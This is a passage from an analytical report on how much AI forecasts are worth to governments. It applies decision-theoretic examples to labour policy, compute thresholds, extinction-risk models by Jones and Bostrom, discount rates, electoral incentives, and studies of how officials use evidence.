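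Both findings could be right. Young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp fall in their employment barely changes the national figures. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose and a hiring boom in technology ended around the time chatbots became popular, and companies that cut back often stop hiring beginners first.

A forecast of which workers AI will affect next would change what a labour ministry pays for:

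| Who is affected first | Where the money should go |
|---|---|
| Young people looking for a first job in an exposed occupation | Apprenticeships and subsidies for employers who hire beginners |
| Experienced workers in a few occupations | Unemployment insurance and retraining for related work |
| Workers in many occupations at once | Income support, since there may be few comparable jobs to retrain for |

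Unemployment insurance often does little for the first group, because many schemes pay only people who have already worked for some time. The third row draws on *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which warns that sudden, widespread automation could overwhelm the usual forms of adjustment.

The same review recommends that governments base security policy on what models have been shown to do, but start support for workers when they observe effects such as job losses and falling wages. A dangerous model is a threat as soon as it exists, while AI affects workers only once employers use it. However, the review also says that governments need years to build the capacity for this support, including budget room for more generous insurance, places on retraining courses, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

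A forecast could therefore be useful several years before any money reaches workers. The ministry needs it least for a payment system that can support any group, since work on that can start before anyone knows who will need it. Courses and apprenticeships depend more on the forecast, because instructors who train programmers can't easily switch to training nurses. Better measurement could provide some of the information about who will need help fairly soon. If monthly payroll data showed the fall in employment spreading to people in their thirties, the ministry could shift new course funding within a year or two, before mass layoffs began.

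### Why compute thresholds go out of date

A law can also miss its target because AI changes after the law is passed. Many AI laws rely on thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been tested.

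Training compute is only a rough measure of danger, however, and efficiency gains make it less reliable. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in 2026 in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If the computing power needed for that capability falls tenfold in four years, the low end of the projection in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new models with the capability will fall below the threshold in 2030. If it falls a hundredfold over the same four years, the high end, they will do so in 2028.

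In general, if a capability needs C operations today and the requirement is divided by g each year, a threshold of T will cover it for

ln(C/T) / ln(g) years

A tenfold fall in four years means that g is about 1.8, and a hundredfold fall means that it is about 3.2.

Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that pose little danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. As computing gets cheaper, developers well behind the leaders will cross the threshold too. It can then burden these developers while missing efficient models that are more dangerous.

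A threshold for training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, which affects how well it performs. In its simulated attacks, AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and it thinks most recent models would do even better with more.

With a good forecast of efficiency, a drafter could write into the law a threshold that falls by about 44 percent a year at the slower pace or 68 percent at the faster one. If the legislature insisted on a single number to last four years, the drafter could set it at 10²⁵ for the slower pace or 10²⁴ for the faster one. The lower number would cover many harmless models at first, so a forecast that ruled out the faster pace could save their developers a lot of unnecessary work. A drafter who couldn't tell which pace was right could start at 10²⁵ and require a review within two years, because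 the threshold would fail after that at the faster pace.

The forecast is worth less if officials can easily correct the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament, so a mistake there may last months instead of years. A government can also avoid the problem by basing its rules on tested capabilities or, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, on the sectors that use AI. Those rules need other forecasts, such as which capabilities will need testing.

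### Betting on one prediction

Poor foresight about thresholds can also lead to political setbacks. In his 2025 essay *Powerless Predictions*, Anton Leicht argues that advocates failed to anticipate how imprecise compute thresholds would become, and that this contributed to the veto of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. He thinks AI policy organisations have access to good predictions but make little use of them, and that almost nobody works out what a forecast implies about which allies to seek or which proposals to draft.

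Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to choose one narrow prediction about AI and build most of its work around it. He argues that commercial and geopolitical pressure usually defeats attempts to restrict AI, so advocates can succeed only during brief openings, such as after the first major misuse or the first visible wave of job losses. Once an opening appears, there is no time to prepare, and an organisation will be credible only if it visibly cared about the issue beforehand. One that expects job losses to come first should therefore ally itself with unions and draft labour policy now. If its prediction is wrong, it may become almost irrelevant, but Leicht expects other organisations to have prepared for other trajectories.

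This is the third column of the ministry's table, where half a programme achieves much less than half as much as a full one. Suppose the next opening is equally likely to concern jobs or cyberattacks. An organisation that specialised in the right topic has a 40 percent chance of getting its policy passed, one that specialised in the wrong topic has no chance, and one that prepared for both has a 10 percent chance either way. Specialising therefore succeeds 20 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for preparing for both. A lone organisation would do better to prepare for both only if that worked more than 20 percent of the time.

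With two organisations, it also matters whether they make the same bet. If their chances of success are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Strategy of the two organisations | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that neither has specialised in the right issue |
|---|---|---|
| Both hedge | 19% | 100% |
| Both bet on the same issue | 32% | 50% |
| They bet on different issues | 40% | 0% |

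Leicht's proposal therefore works best if somebody ensures that organisations' bets differ. He hopes that funding, public attention and private initiative will do this, and warns against organisations all making similar decisions. That is a real danger in a small field where people read the same forecasts and apply to the same funders. A funder could reduce it by supporting organisations with different predictions, including some it considers unlikely.

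The proposal also relies on predicting politics, where Nardo's review suggested that AI forecasters have done worse than on technology. Leicht replies that an organisation only needs a clearer view than its competitors. In the example, though, an organisation that picks the right issue 60 percent of the time succeeds 24 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Most of the benefit comes from preparing well for any one issue. Specialising may also make an organisation's forecasts less trustworthy, because it needs its chosen problem to occur.

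A government, by contrast, is responsible for whichever problem comes first, and if it prepares for the wrong one, citizens who had no say in the choice bear the losses. It also doesn't need to establish its standing to speak about jobs or security. It should therefore spread its preparation across the plausible trajectories while letting individual agencies specialise. Britain, for example, gives cyber defence to the NCSC and employment to a separate department.

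Some of a government's resources are still hard to divide. A legislature may have time for only one major AI bill in a session, and a bill that tries to cover every harm may not pass. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI. That agreement will have to concentrate on a few demands. A forecast of which harms will come first is worth more for choosing those demands than for dividing a budget that can cover several problems.

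## How the value depends on the policymaker's objectives

A forecast's value also depends on the policymaker's objectives. Suppose three policymakers share the running example's prior of 0.3 and face the same cost of 20 for rules, but put the loss in the fast world at 30, 100 and 1,000. Their losses may differ because they expect different events or because they care differently about the same events. All three can buy the forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. The last column for each forecast adds preparation, which costs 4 in either world. In the fast world, the government also pays 20 to activate the rules and still suffers a tenth of the loss.

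| Loss in the fast world | Best choice between rules and waiting, without a forecast | Value of the 80% forecast | The same, with preparation available | Value of a perfect forecast | The same, with preparation available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Wait | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | Rules now | 6.4 | 1.1 | 14 | 7 |
| 1,000 | Rules now | 0 | 2.7 | 14 | 14 |

If the only options are rules and waiting, the 80 percent forecast is useless to the least worried and the most worried policymakers. After an alarm, the least worried policymaker expects to lose 0.63 × 30 = 19 by waiting, less than the 20 that rules cost, so they wait. After an all-clear, the most worried policymaker expects to lose 97 by waiting, so they keep the rules. The forecast has value only if the loss is between about 32 and 207. Its value peaks at 8.4 when the loss is 67, where the two options are equally good without a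 forecast. To change the decision, the forecast would have to be right more than 82 percent of the time for the least worried policymaker and more than 95 percent for the most worried.

Preparation makes the forecast less valuable to the policymaker in the middle and more valuable to the most worried one. An extra option can lower the expected cost both with and without a forecast, and the forecast's value is the difference between those two costs. When the loss is 100, preparation saves 7 without a forecast but only 1.7 with one. When the loss is 1,000, preparation saves nothing without a forecast, because rules are still the best choice. After an all-clear, however, preparation costs less than rules and is much less dangerous than waiting, so it lowers the expected cost from 20 to about 16.

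### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

The loss of 1,000 might represent human extinction, which an economist would weigh against the growth that AI could bring. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models this choice as a society deciding how long to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed probability of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk occur at once, and if people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption forever.

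The society should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk of extinction

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the left side is about 6. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the right side is 10 and society should use the AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5 and society shouldn't use it at all.

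How long to continue at a risk of 1 percent depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. At γ = 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Value of learning whether the annual risk is 1% or 2% |
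|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 5% of expected welfare |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0.3% |

The last column applies the value-of-information formula to Jones's model, for a policymaker who thinks the two risks are equally likely, and isn't in his paper. At γ = 1, this policymaker would use the AI for about seven and a half years without knowing which risk is the true one, and for either forty years or none if they knew. At γ = 2, they would use it for just under a year without knowing, and for either four and a half years or none if they knew, so a mistake loses much less welfare. Even perfectly safe AI that brought unlimited consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth at γ = 2, so no forecast about the risks of AI-driven growth can be worth more than that.

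Jones chose the 1 and 2 percent risks for illustration. His second model does not need such an assumption, because it calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in return for AI. It assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
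|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

These percentages are decision thresholds, so they determine which policymakers would benefit from a better estimate of the risk. In the *Conditional Trees* study, worried experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 an average probability of 17 percent and superforecasters gave it 0.25 percent. If those figures were the risk of using the technology, a policymaker with γ = 1 would accept it on either estimate and gain nothing from settling the dispute. A policymaker with γ = 2 who expected only faster growth would accept AI on the superforecasters' estimate and reject it on the experts', so settling the dispute would be very valuable to them. If they also expected AI to halve the death rate, their threshold would rise to 29 percent, which is above both estimates, so settling the dispute would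 not change their decision.

Longer lives have such a large effect because, unlike extra consumption, they don't lose value as people get richer. For a cautious government, forecasting AI's effect on medicine may therefore be more useful than forecasting its effect on GDP. Jones's model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. It also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which many would dispute.

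### People alive today and future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) emphasises longer lives even more. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who are already alive. On average, they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

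Waiting can still be better than launching immediately, because safety research may reduce the risk. Bostrom's solution for the best launch date implies launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 percent. If it removes 50 percent, the threshold drops to about 3 percent because each year of waiting reduces the risk more.

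As safety research gets faster, the best delay first lengthens and then shortens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a launch with an initial risk of 50 percent should go ahead immediately if research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, because waiting achieves too little. The launch should wait 9.4 years if research removes 10 percent a year, but only 3.9 years if research removes 50 percent, because the work finishes sooner. A policymaker with this objective could therefore make a serious mistake by misjudging the productivity of safety research, which was also the main unknown in Li Gan's model.

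The arrival date matters much less for deciding how long to pause. Bostrom's more detailed version assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built the system, when researchers can study it directly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until the system is built, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years whether the system arrives now, in five years or in ten, and 11 months if it arrives in twenty. A forecast of the date could still help a government avoid pausing too early. Bostrom warns that after a premature pause, people might decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

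He also estimates the value of safety tests, which is one of the few direct estimates of the value of information in this field. The decision-maker initially gives equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent. Each time research reduces the risk by a fifth, a test returns a "fail" with probability equal to the remaining risk. The table shows three of his eight scenarios.

| When the system becomes available | Effect of tests on the average launch date | Average risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain in expected welfare |
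|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with slower safety progress after the first 16 months | 1.15 years later | 22.9%, 20.6% | 3.58% |
| Now, with faster safety progress after the first 16 months | 2.07 years earlier | 15.4%, 16.9% | 2.95% |
| In 20 years, with safety improving by 10% a year until then | 0.05 years earlier | 4.2%, 4.2% | 0.06% |

The tests are most valuable when the system arrives before researchers have had time to make it safe. In the middle row, they raise the average risk at launch but are still worthwhile because they let safe systems launch sooner. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The tests' value also depends on whether decision-makers respond to the results.

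Counting future generations makes delay much easier to justify. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A ten-year delay gives up about one part in 100,000 of that future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.001 percentage points. The same delay is very bad for people alive today, since at Bostrom's death rate about 22 percent of them would die before it ended. A policymaker who counts future people equally is therefore like the one with a loss of 1,000, who would relax after an all-clear only if there were a fairly safe alternative to rules.

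Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and he leaves the interests of future generations for other work. Most governments fit neither Bostrom's framework nor one that counts future generations, because they give little weight to people who will live thousands of years from now and much less weight to foreigners than Bostrom's calculation does.

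### The discount rate

Discounting later costs and benefits has little effect on decisions about near-term dangers. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a harm three years away still counts about 82 percent as much as the same harm today. As AI timelines get shorter, policymakers with different discount rates should therefore find it easier to agree.

For projects whose benefits arrive later, the discount rate can determine whether a forecast has any value. Suppose a government can spend 20 now on an international inspectorate that would prevent a harm of 100 in thirty years. The harm has a 30 percent chance of occurring, and a forecast of whether it will occur is right 80 percent of the time.

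| Annual discount rate | Present value of the harm | Best choice without a forecast | Value of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | Build the inspectorate | 7.9 |
| 3% | 41 | Don't build it | 2.3 |
| 7% | 13 | Don't build it | 0 |

Patient people don't always favour more caution about AI. At γ = 2, Jones finds that society should accept a 7.1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. When he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

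Bostrom finds a similar reversal. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research removes 1 percent of that risk a year, a policymaker who doesn't discount should launch advanced AI at once. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the best delay is 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for much less. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once, since an impatient person wants the better life soon. A policymaker therefore can't work out whether impatience favours speed without forecasting what advanced AI would bring.

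### Keeping a lead over a rival state

Some governments worry at least as much about losing their lead in AI as about its dangers. Li Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

In the running example, suppose rules would delay AI development by six months. If the country's lead is four months, the rival overtakes the country, which the government counts as a further loss of 40. If the lead is eight months, the country stays ahead and there is no further loss. If the two leads are equally likely, the average loss from rules rises from 20 to 40, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. At the prior of 0.3, the government now waits.

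The 80 percent forecast is worth 8.8 to this government, compared with 6.4 to one that doesn't care about its lead. All of the value now comes from the alarm, the only result that would lead the government to accept the risk of falling behind. If being overtaken counted as a loss of 100, rules would lead to an average loss of 70 and even an alarm wouldn't justify them, so the forecast would be worth nothing.

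Information about the rival can be valuable too. If the government learned in advance that its lead was eight months, it would impose rules at a cost of 20 instead of waiting at a cost of 30. Learning the size of the lead is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. An intelligence agency may be better able to provide this information than a panel of forecasters. The example assumes that the rival doesn't change its own plans in response.

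The objective also affects which kind of rule the government should choose. A ceiling on risk fixes the level of danger, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Gan points out that requiring developers to use fixed shares of their computing power for each purpose fixes the dates instead and lets the danger vary. A government that cares most about its lead would prefer fixed shares, but it would need a study of safety research to find out how much danger it was accepting. A government with a risk ceiling would need the same study to find out how far it might fall behind.

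### Workers and owners

So far, a dollar has counted equally whoever gains or loses it. Suppose fast automation would cost workers 40 in lost wages, and a support scheme that prevents this loss would cost company owners 20. The scheme has to start before anyone knows whether automation will be fast, and the owners pay for it either way. The probability of fast automation is 0.3.

If a dollar is worth less to richer people, the loss to workers should count for more. The size of the adjustment depends on γ, which also governs how much risk society should accept in Jones's model. If owners consume twice as much as workers, a worker's dollar counts for 2^γ times as much as an owner's.

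| Risk aversion (γ) | Weight on a worker's dollar | Weighted loss to workers | Best choice without a forecast | Value of the 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | No scheme | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | Start the scheme | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 160 | Start the scheme | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 320 | Start the scheme | 0 |

A moderate concern for equality makes the forecast much more valuable, because it brings the decision close to the threshold for starting the scheme. A government with a very strong concern for equality starts the scheme regardless of the forecast. Two ministries that agree on the economics of automation could therefore disagree about whether to pay for a forecast of it.

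A policymaker who cares about fairness might also favour faster AI. Jones notes that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to take risks for it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving them priority would mean launching sooner. Both arguments assume that these people would share in the gains. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would bear the same risk of catastrophe for much less benefit. A government that gives priority to the poor therefore also needs a forecast of who will receive the income from AI.

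### Elections

Politicians also have objectives of their own, such as getting re-elected. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters in each of the 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, most of which was direct payments, but on average did not reward it for preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters.

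Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness nevertheless prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. They suggest several reasons why voters might overlook this benefit. Relief often goes directly to individuals, while everyone shares the benefits of preparedness. Preparedness also gets less news coverage, its benefits may come only under a later president, and voters don't see the damage it prevents. Voters may also be short-sighted.

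More recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that voters don't want preparedness. In national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024), large majorities preferred prevention to relief and said they would reward candidates for it. Support held up when prevention required higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Surveys measure what people want when asked, while election results also depend on what voters have heard. The two studies are therefore consistent if voters value preparedness but seldom learn that the government has paid for it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

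AI policy could have the same problem. Suppose a quarter of the harm in the fast world would occur before the next election, and the office-holder cares only about that part. The loss they count falls from 100 to 25, while rules still cost 20. The office-holder therefore waits even after an alarm, so the 80 percent forecast is worth nothing to them, although it is worth 6.4 to a government that cares about the whole loss. If good publicity halved the political cost of rules to 10, an alarm would be enough to make the office-holder act. The forecast would then be worth 2.2 to the office-holder and 16.4 to society, because without it the office-holder would wait and society would bear the expected loss.

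A more detailed forecast can make society worse off when the person using it has different aims from society's. In this version of the example, the 25% probability is the chance that all the harm in the fast world occurs before the election.

| What the office-holder learns for certain | When the office-holder imposes rules | Value to the office-holder | Gain to society compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
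| Whether the world is fast | In every fast world | 1.5 | 24 |
| Whether the world is fast, and whether the harm comes before the election | Only if the harm comes before the election | 6 | 6 |

The office-holder would pay four times as much for the forecast with dates, because it lets them leave three-quarters of the scenarios with fast AI progress to their successor. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that more information is better for the person deciding. Anyone buying forecasts on the public's behalf should therefore consider how the office-holder's incentives differ from the public's before asking for more precise dates.

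### Policymakers who don't use expected cost

All of these policymakers weight each outcome by its probability. Some people reject that approach for AI because they don't trust the probabilities. One alternative is to follow a worst-case rule and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Another is to minimise the largest possible opportunity loss, usually called regret.

| Option | Cost in the fast world | Cost in the slow world | Regret in the fast world | Regret in the slow world |
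|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules now | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Prepare | 34 | 4 | 14 | 4 |

A policymaker who follows the worst-case rule chooses rules now, because their cost is never above 20. Under this rule, even a perfect forecast is worth nothing in advance, because it might reveal the fast world, where the cost would still be 20. The 80 percent forecast wouldn't even change the decision, because an all-clear doesn't rule out the fast world. This policymaker can gain only from research that might eliminate the worst possibility. Gan's regulator is in a similar position, because its promises have to hold for every level of research productivity that it can't rule out.

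Without a forecast, a policymaker who minimises the largest possible regret prepares, which limits that regret to 14. With the 80 percent forecast, the best plan is to impose rules after an alarm and prepare after an all-clear. Average regret is then 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 in the fast world and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 in the slow one. The larger figure is 7.2, so the forecast is worth 14 − 7.2 = 6.8 by this standard. The policymaker who uses the prior of 0.3 values it at only 1.1, because the improvement is in the less likely world.

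A well-known weakness of the regret rule is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes an international pause that would cost 10 in the fast world and 60 in the slow one. The policymaker rejects the pause because its largest regret is 60. But the pause lowers the best possible cost in the fast world to 10, which raises the regret of preparing in that world to 24. The largest regret of imposing rules is still 20, so adding the rejected pause makes the policymaker switch from preparing to imposing rules.

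Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. In one common version, the policymaker judges each option by its highest expected loss under any probability that seems reasonable. This can make free information seem harmful, as Eichberger and Pasichnichenko found for some attitudes to ambiguity.

Suppose the policymaker is confident that the probability of the fast world is 0.3, and therefore prepares at an expected cost of 13. They are about to learn whether the leading AI companies have stopped publishing their research. If the companies have stopped, they might be hiding breakthroughs, or they might have nothing to report. Their silence could therefore be a sign of the fast world that is right 80 percent of the time, or an equally reliable sign of the slow world. The policymaker refuses to say how likely each interpretation is.

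If the companies have gone silent, the probability of the fast world is 0.63 on one interpretation and 0.10 on the other. If they are still publishing, the two probabilities are swapped. Either way, the policymaker judges preparation by the higher probability, which gives a cost of 4 + 30 × 0.63, or about 23, and so chooses rules, which cost 20. The policymaker knows beforehand that either finding will lead to this choice, and would therefore pay up to 7 to avoid learning whether the companies are still publishing, even though the information is free and could be ignored.

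Critics reply that this shows a fault in the rule, since the news itself does no harm. Under either interpretation, the probability of the fast world still has to average 0.3, so silence and continued publication can't both be bad news. The policymaker treats both as bad news by adopting one interpretation if the companies are silent and the other if they keep publishing. Someone who gave the two interpretations equal weight would stay at 0.3 after either result and continue to prepare, so the news would have no value.

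A defender of ambiguity aversion can avoid the problem by committing in advance to a complete plan. Preparing regardless of the news gives a loss of 13 under both interpretations, so the policymaker would adopt that plan and be no worse off for reading the news. But once the news arrives, the same cautious reasoning will make rules look better than the plan, and the policymaker has to follow the plan anyway. A government that wants to be cautious about uncertain evidence could therefore write down what it will do after each possible result before it sees any result.

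## Whether policymakers act on forecasts, and how others react

In the running example, the forecast that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 6.4 to a government choosing between rules and waiting. That figure assumes the government acts on the forecast and nobody else responds to it. In practice, officials may ignore or misread a forecast, and companies and rival states may change their plans after seeing it.

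### Experiments with officials

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research changes what officials do as well as what they believe. At a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented studies showing that the letters persuade more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such reminders.

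Attending the session raised the probability of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, compared with about 32 percent in the control group. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so each invitation raised the probability by about 4 points. Since 68 percent of the control group didn't use reminders, the session changed the policy of very roughly 15 percent of the attending mayors who wouldn't otherwise have used them, or 6 percent of such mayors among those invited.

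These figures may be too high for AI policy. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial, unlike rules for AI developers. The researchers also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well. On the other hand, a government that commissions a forecast for a decision it already faces should be more likely to use it than a mayor who hears about research at a conference.

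In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of studies on programmes for young children. To see the results, officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Those who saw a result usually moved their estimate towards it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by enough. One study had almost 11 times as many participants as another, so under simple assumptions officials should have given it 11 times as much weight relative to what they already believed, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

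In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found similar insensitivity among 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each participant assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment, then saw hypothetical results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with either narrow or wide confidence intervals.

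Participants revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than an ideal reasoner with the same starting beliefs would, and to give a range 31 percent too narrow. The policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but their biases were no worse. Hjort and colleagues found that the Brazilian officials also underrated differences in precision but did not favour good news, so the evidence for a good-news bias is mixed.

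That is a problem for AI forecasts, which are often imprecise. As the earlier example of an overconfident team showed, a government can lose by following a forecast it trusts too much. Getting officials to use forecasts more therefore helps only if they also know how far to trust them. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to differences in precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Long-range AI forecasts have no sample size, but a count of the forecaster's past correct and incorrect predictions might serve the same purpose.

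### Forecasts and public opinion

Forecasts could also affect policy indirectly, by persuading voters to demand action. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no timeline.

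*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports that earlier dates for AI progress generally didn't make people more concerned about job losses or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the study's three timelines made people somewhat more worried about unemployment on average, but didn't change which policies they supported. Only the 2060 timeline raised worry about job loss significantly by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the earlier ones.

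A survey like this can show whether a forecast is likely to create pressure from voters, but not what a minister would do after a confidential briefing. Governments often act on technical matters that few voters follow. The participants also read only one short text, while people may encounter real forecasts repeatedly and from sources they trust. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points. Still, the experiment is evidence that publicising an early date won't by itself create the sense of urgency that Brundage thought policymakers need.

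Visible progress may be more persuasive. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 500 or so a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. The surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, including the publicity about AI's risks. But they suggest that officials can change their views quickly, so more of them may read a forecast just after a striking event than before it. In the same surveys, 52 percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

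### Are the probabilities good enough to justify policy?

Officials may also have a good reason to ignore a forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that it can't give one by citing a number nobody can justify. This matters most when a policy places heavy burdens on people and some bear much more than others. A ban on releasing open models, for example, would require a sacrifice from everyone who benefits from them.

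A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing similar enough to AI-caused extinction has ever happened. Past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution don't help predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, which is partly possible for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical events. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which differs widely from one forecaster to another. In the *Conditional Trees* study, the worried experts' average probability of extinction was 68 times the superforecasters'.

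The objection doesn't apply to most of the forecasts discussed so far. Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. A forecast of next year's cyber capabilities can extend a measured trend, and anyone can check it a year later. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is harder to classify, because AGI has no close precedent either, but forecasters can test the trends behind the date as they go. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of precedent as a matter of degree.

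A decision theorist would reply that a government can't avoid these probabilities by refusing to state them. If rules cost 20 and would prevent a loss of 100, a government that rejects them is acting as though the probability of that loss were below 0.2. Inaction therefore needs a justification too, but the fairness objection remains, because expected-cost calculations don't account for whether the people who pay for a policy could reasonably reject the case for it. Preparation is easier to defend on both grounds, because it costs much less than rules if progress is slow, and people who disagree strongly about the probability can still accept it.

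Ajeya Cotra of METR responded to the original essay in *Science and speculation* (May 2026). She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk of extinction but has some sympathy for their standard of evidence. She compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence under strict rules that guard against bias. She thinks that if governments relaxed the expectation that policy should follow established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI regulation.

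She worries that science is too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. AI can change before researchers finish a study of it. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

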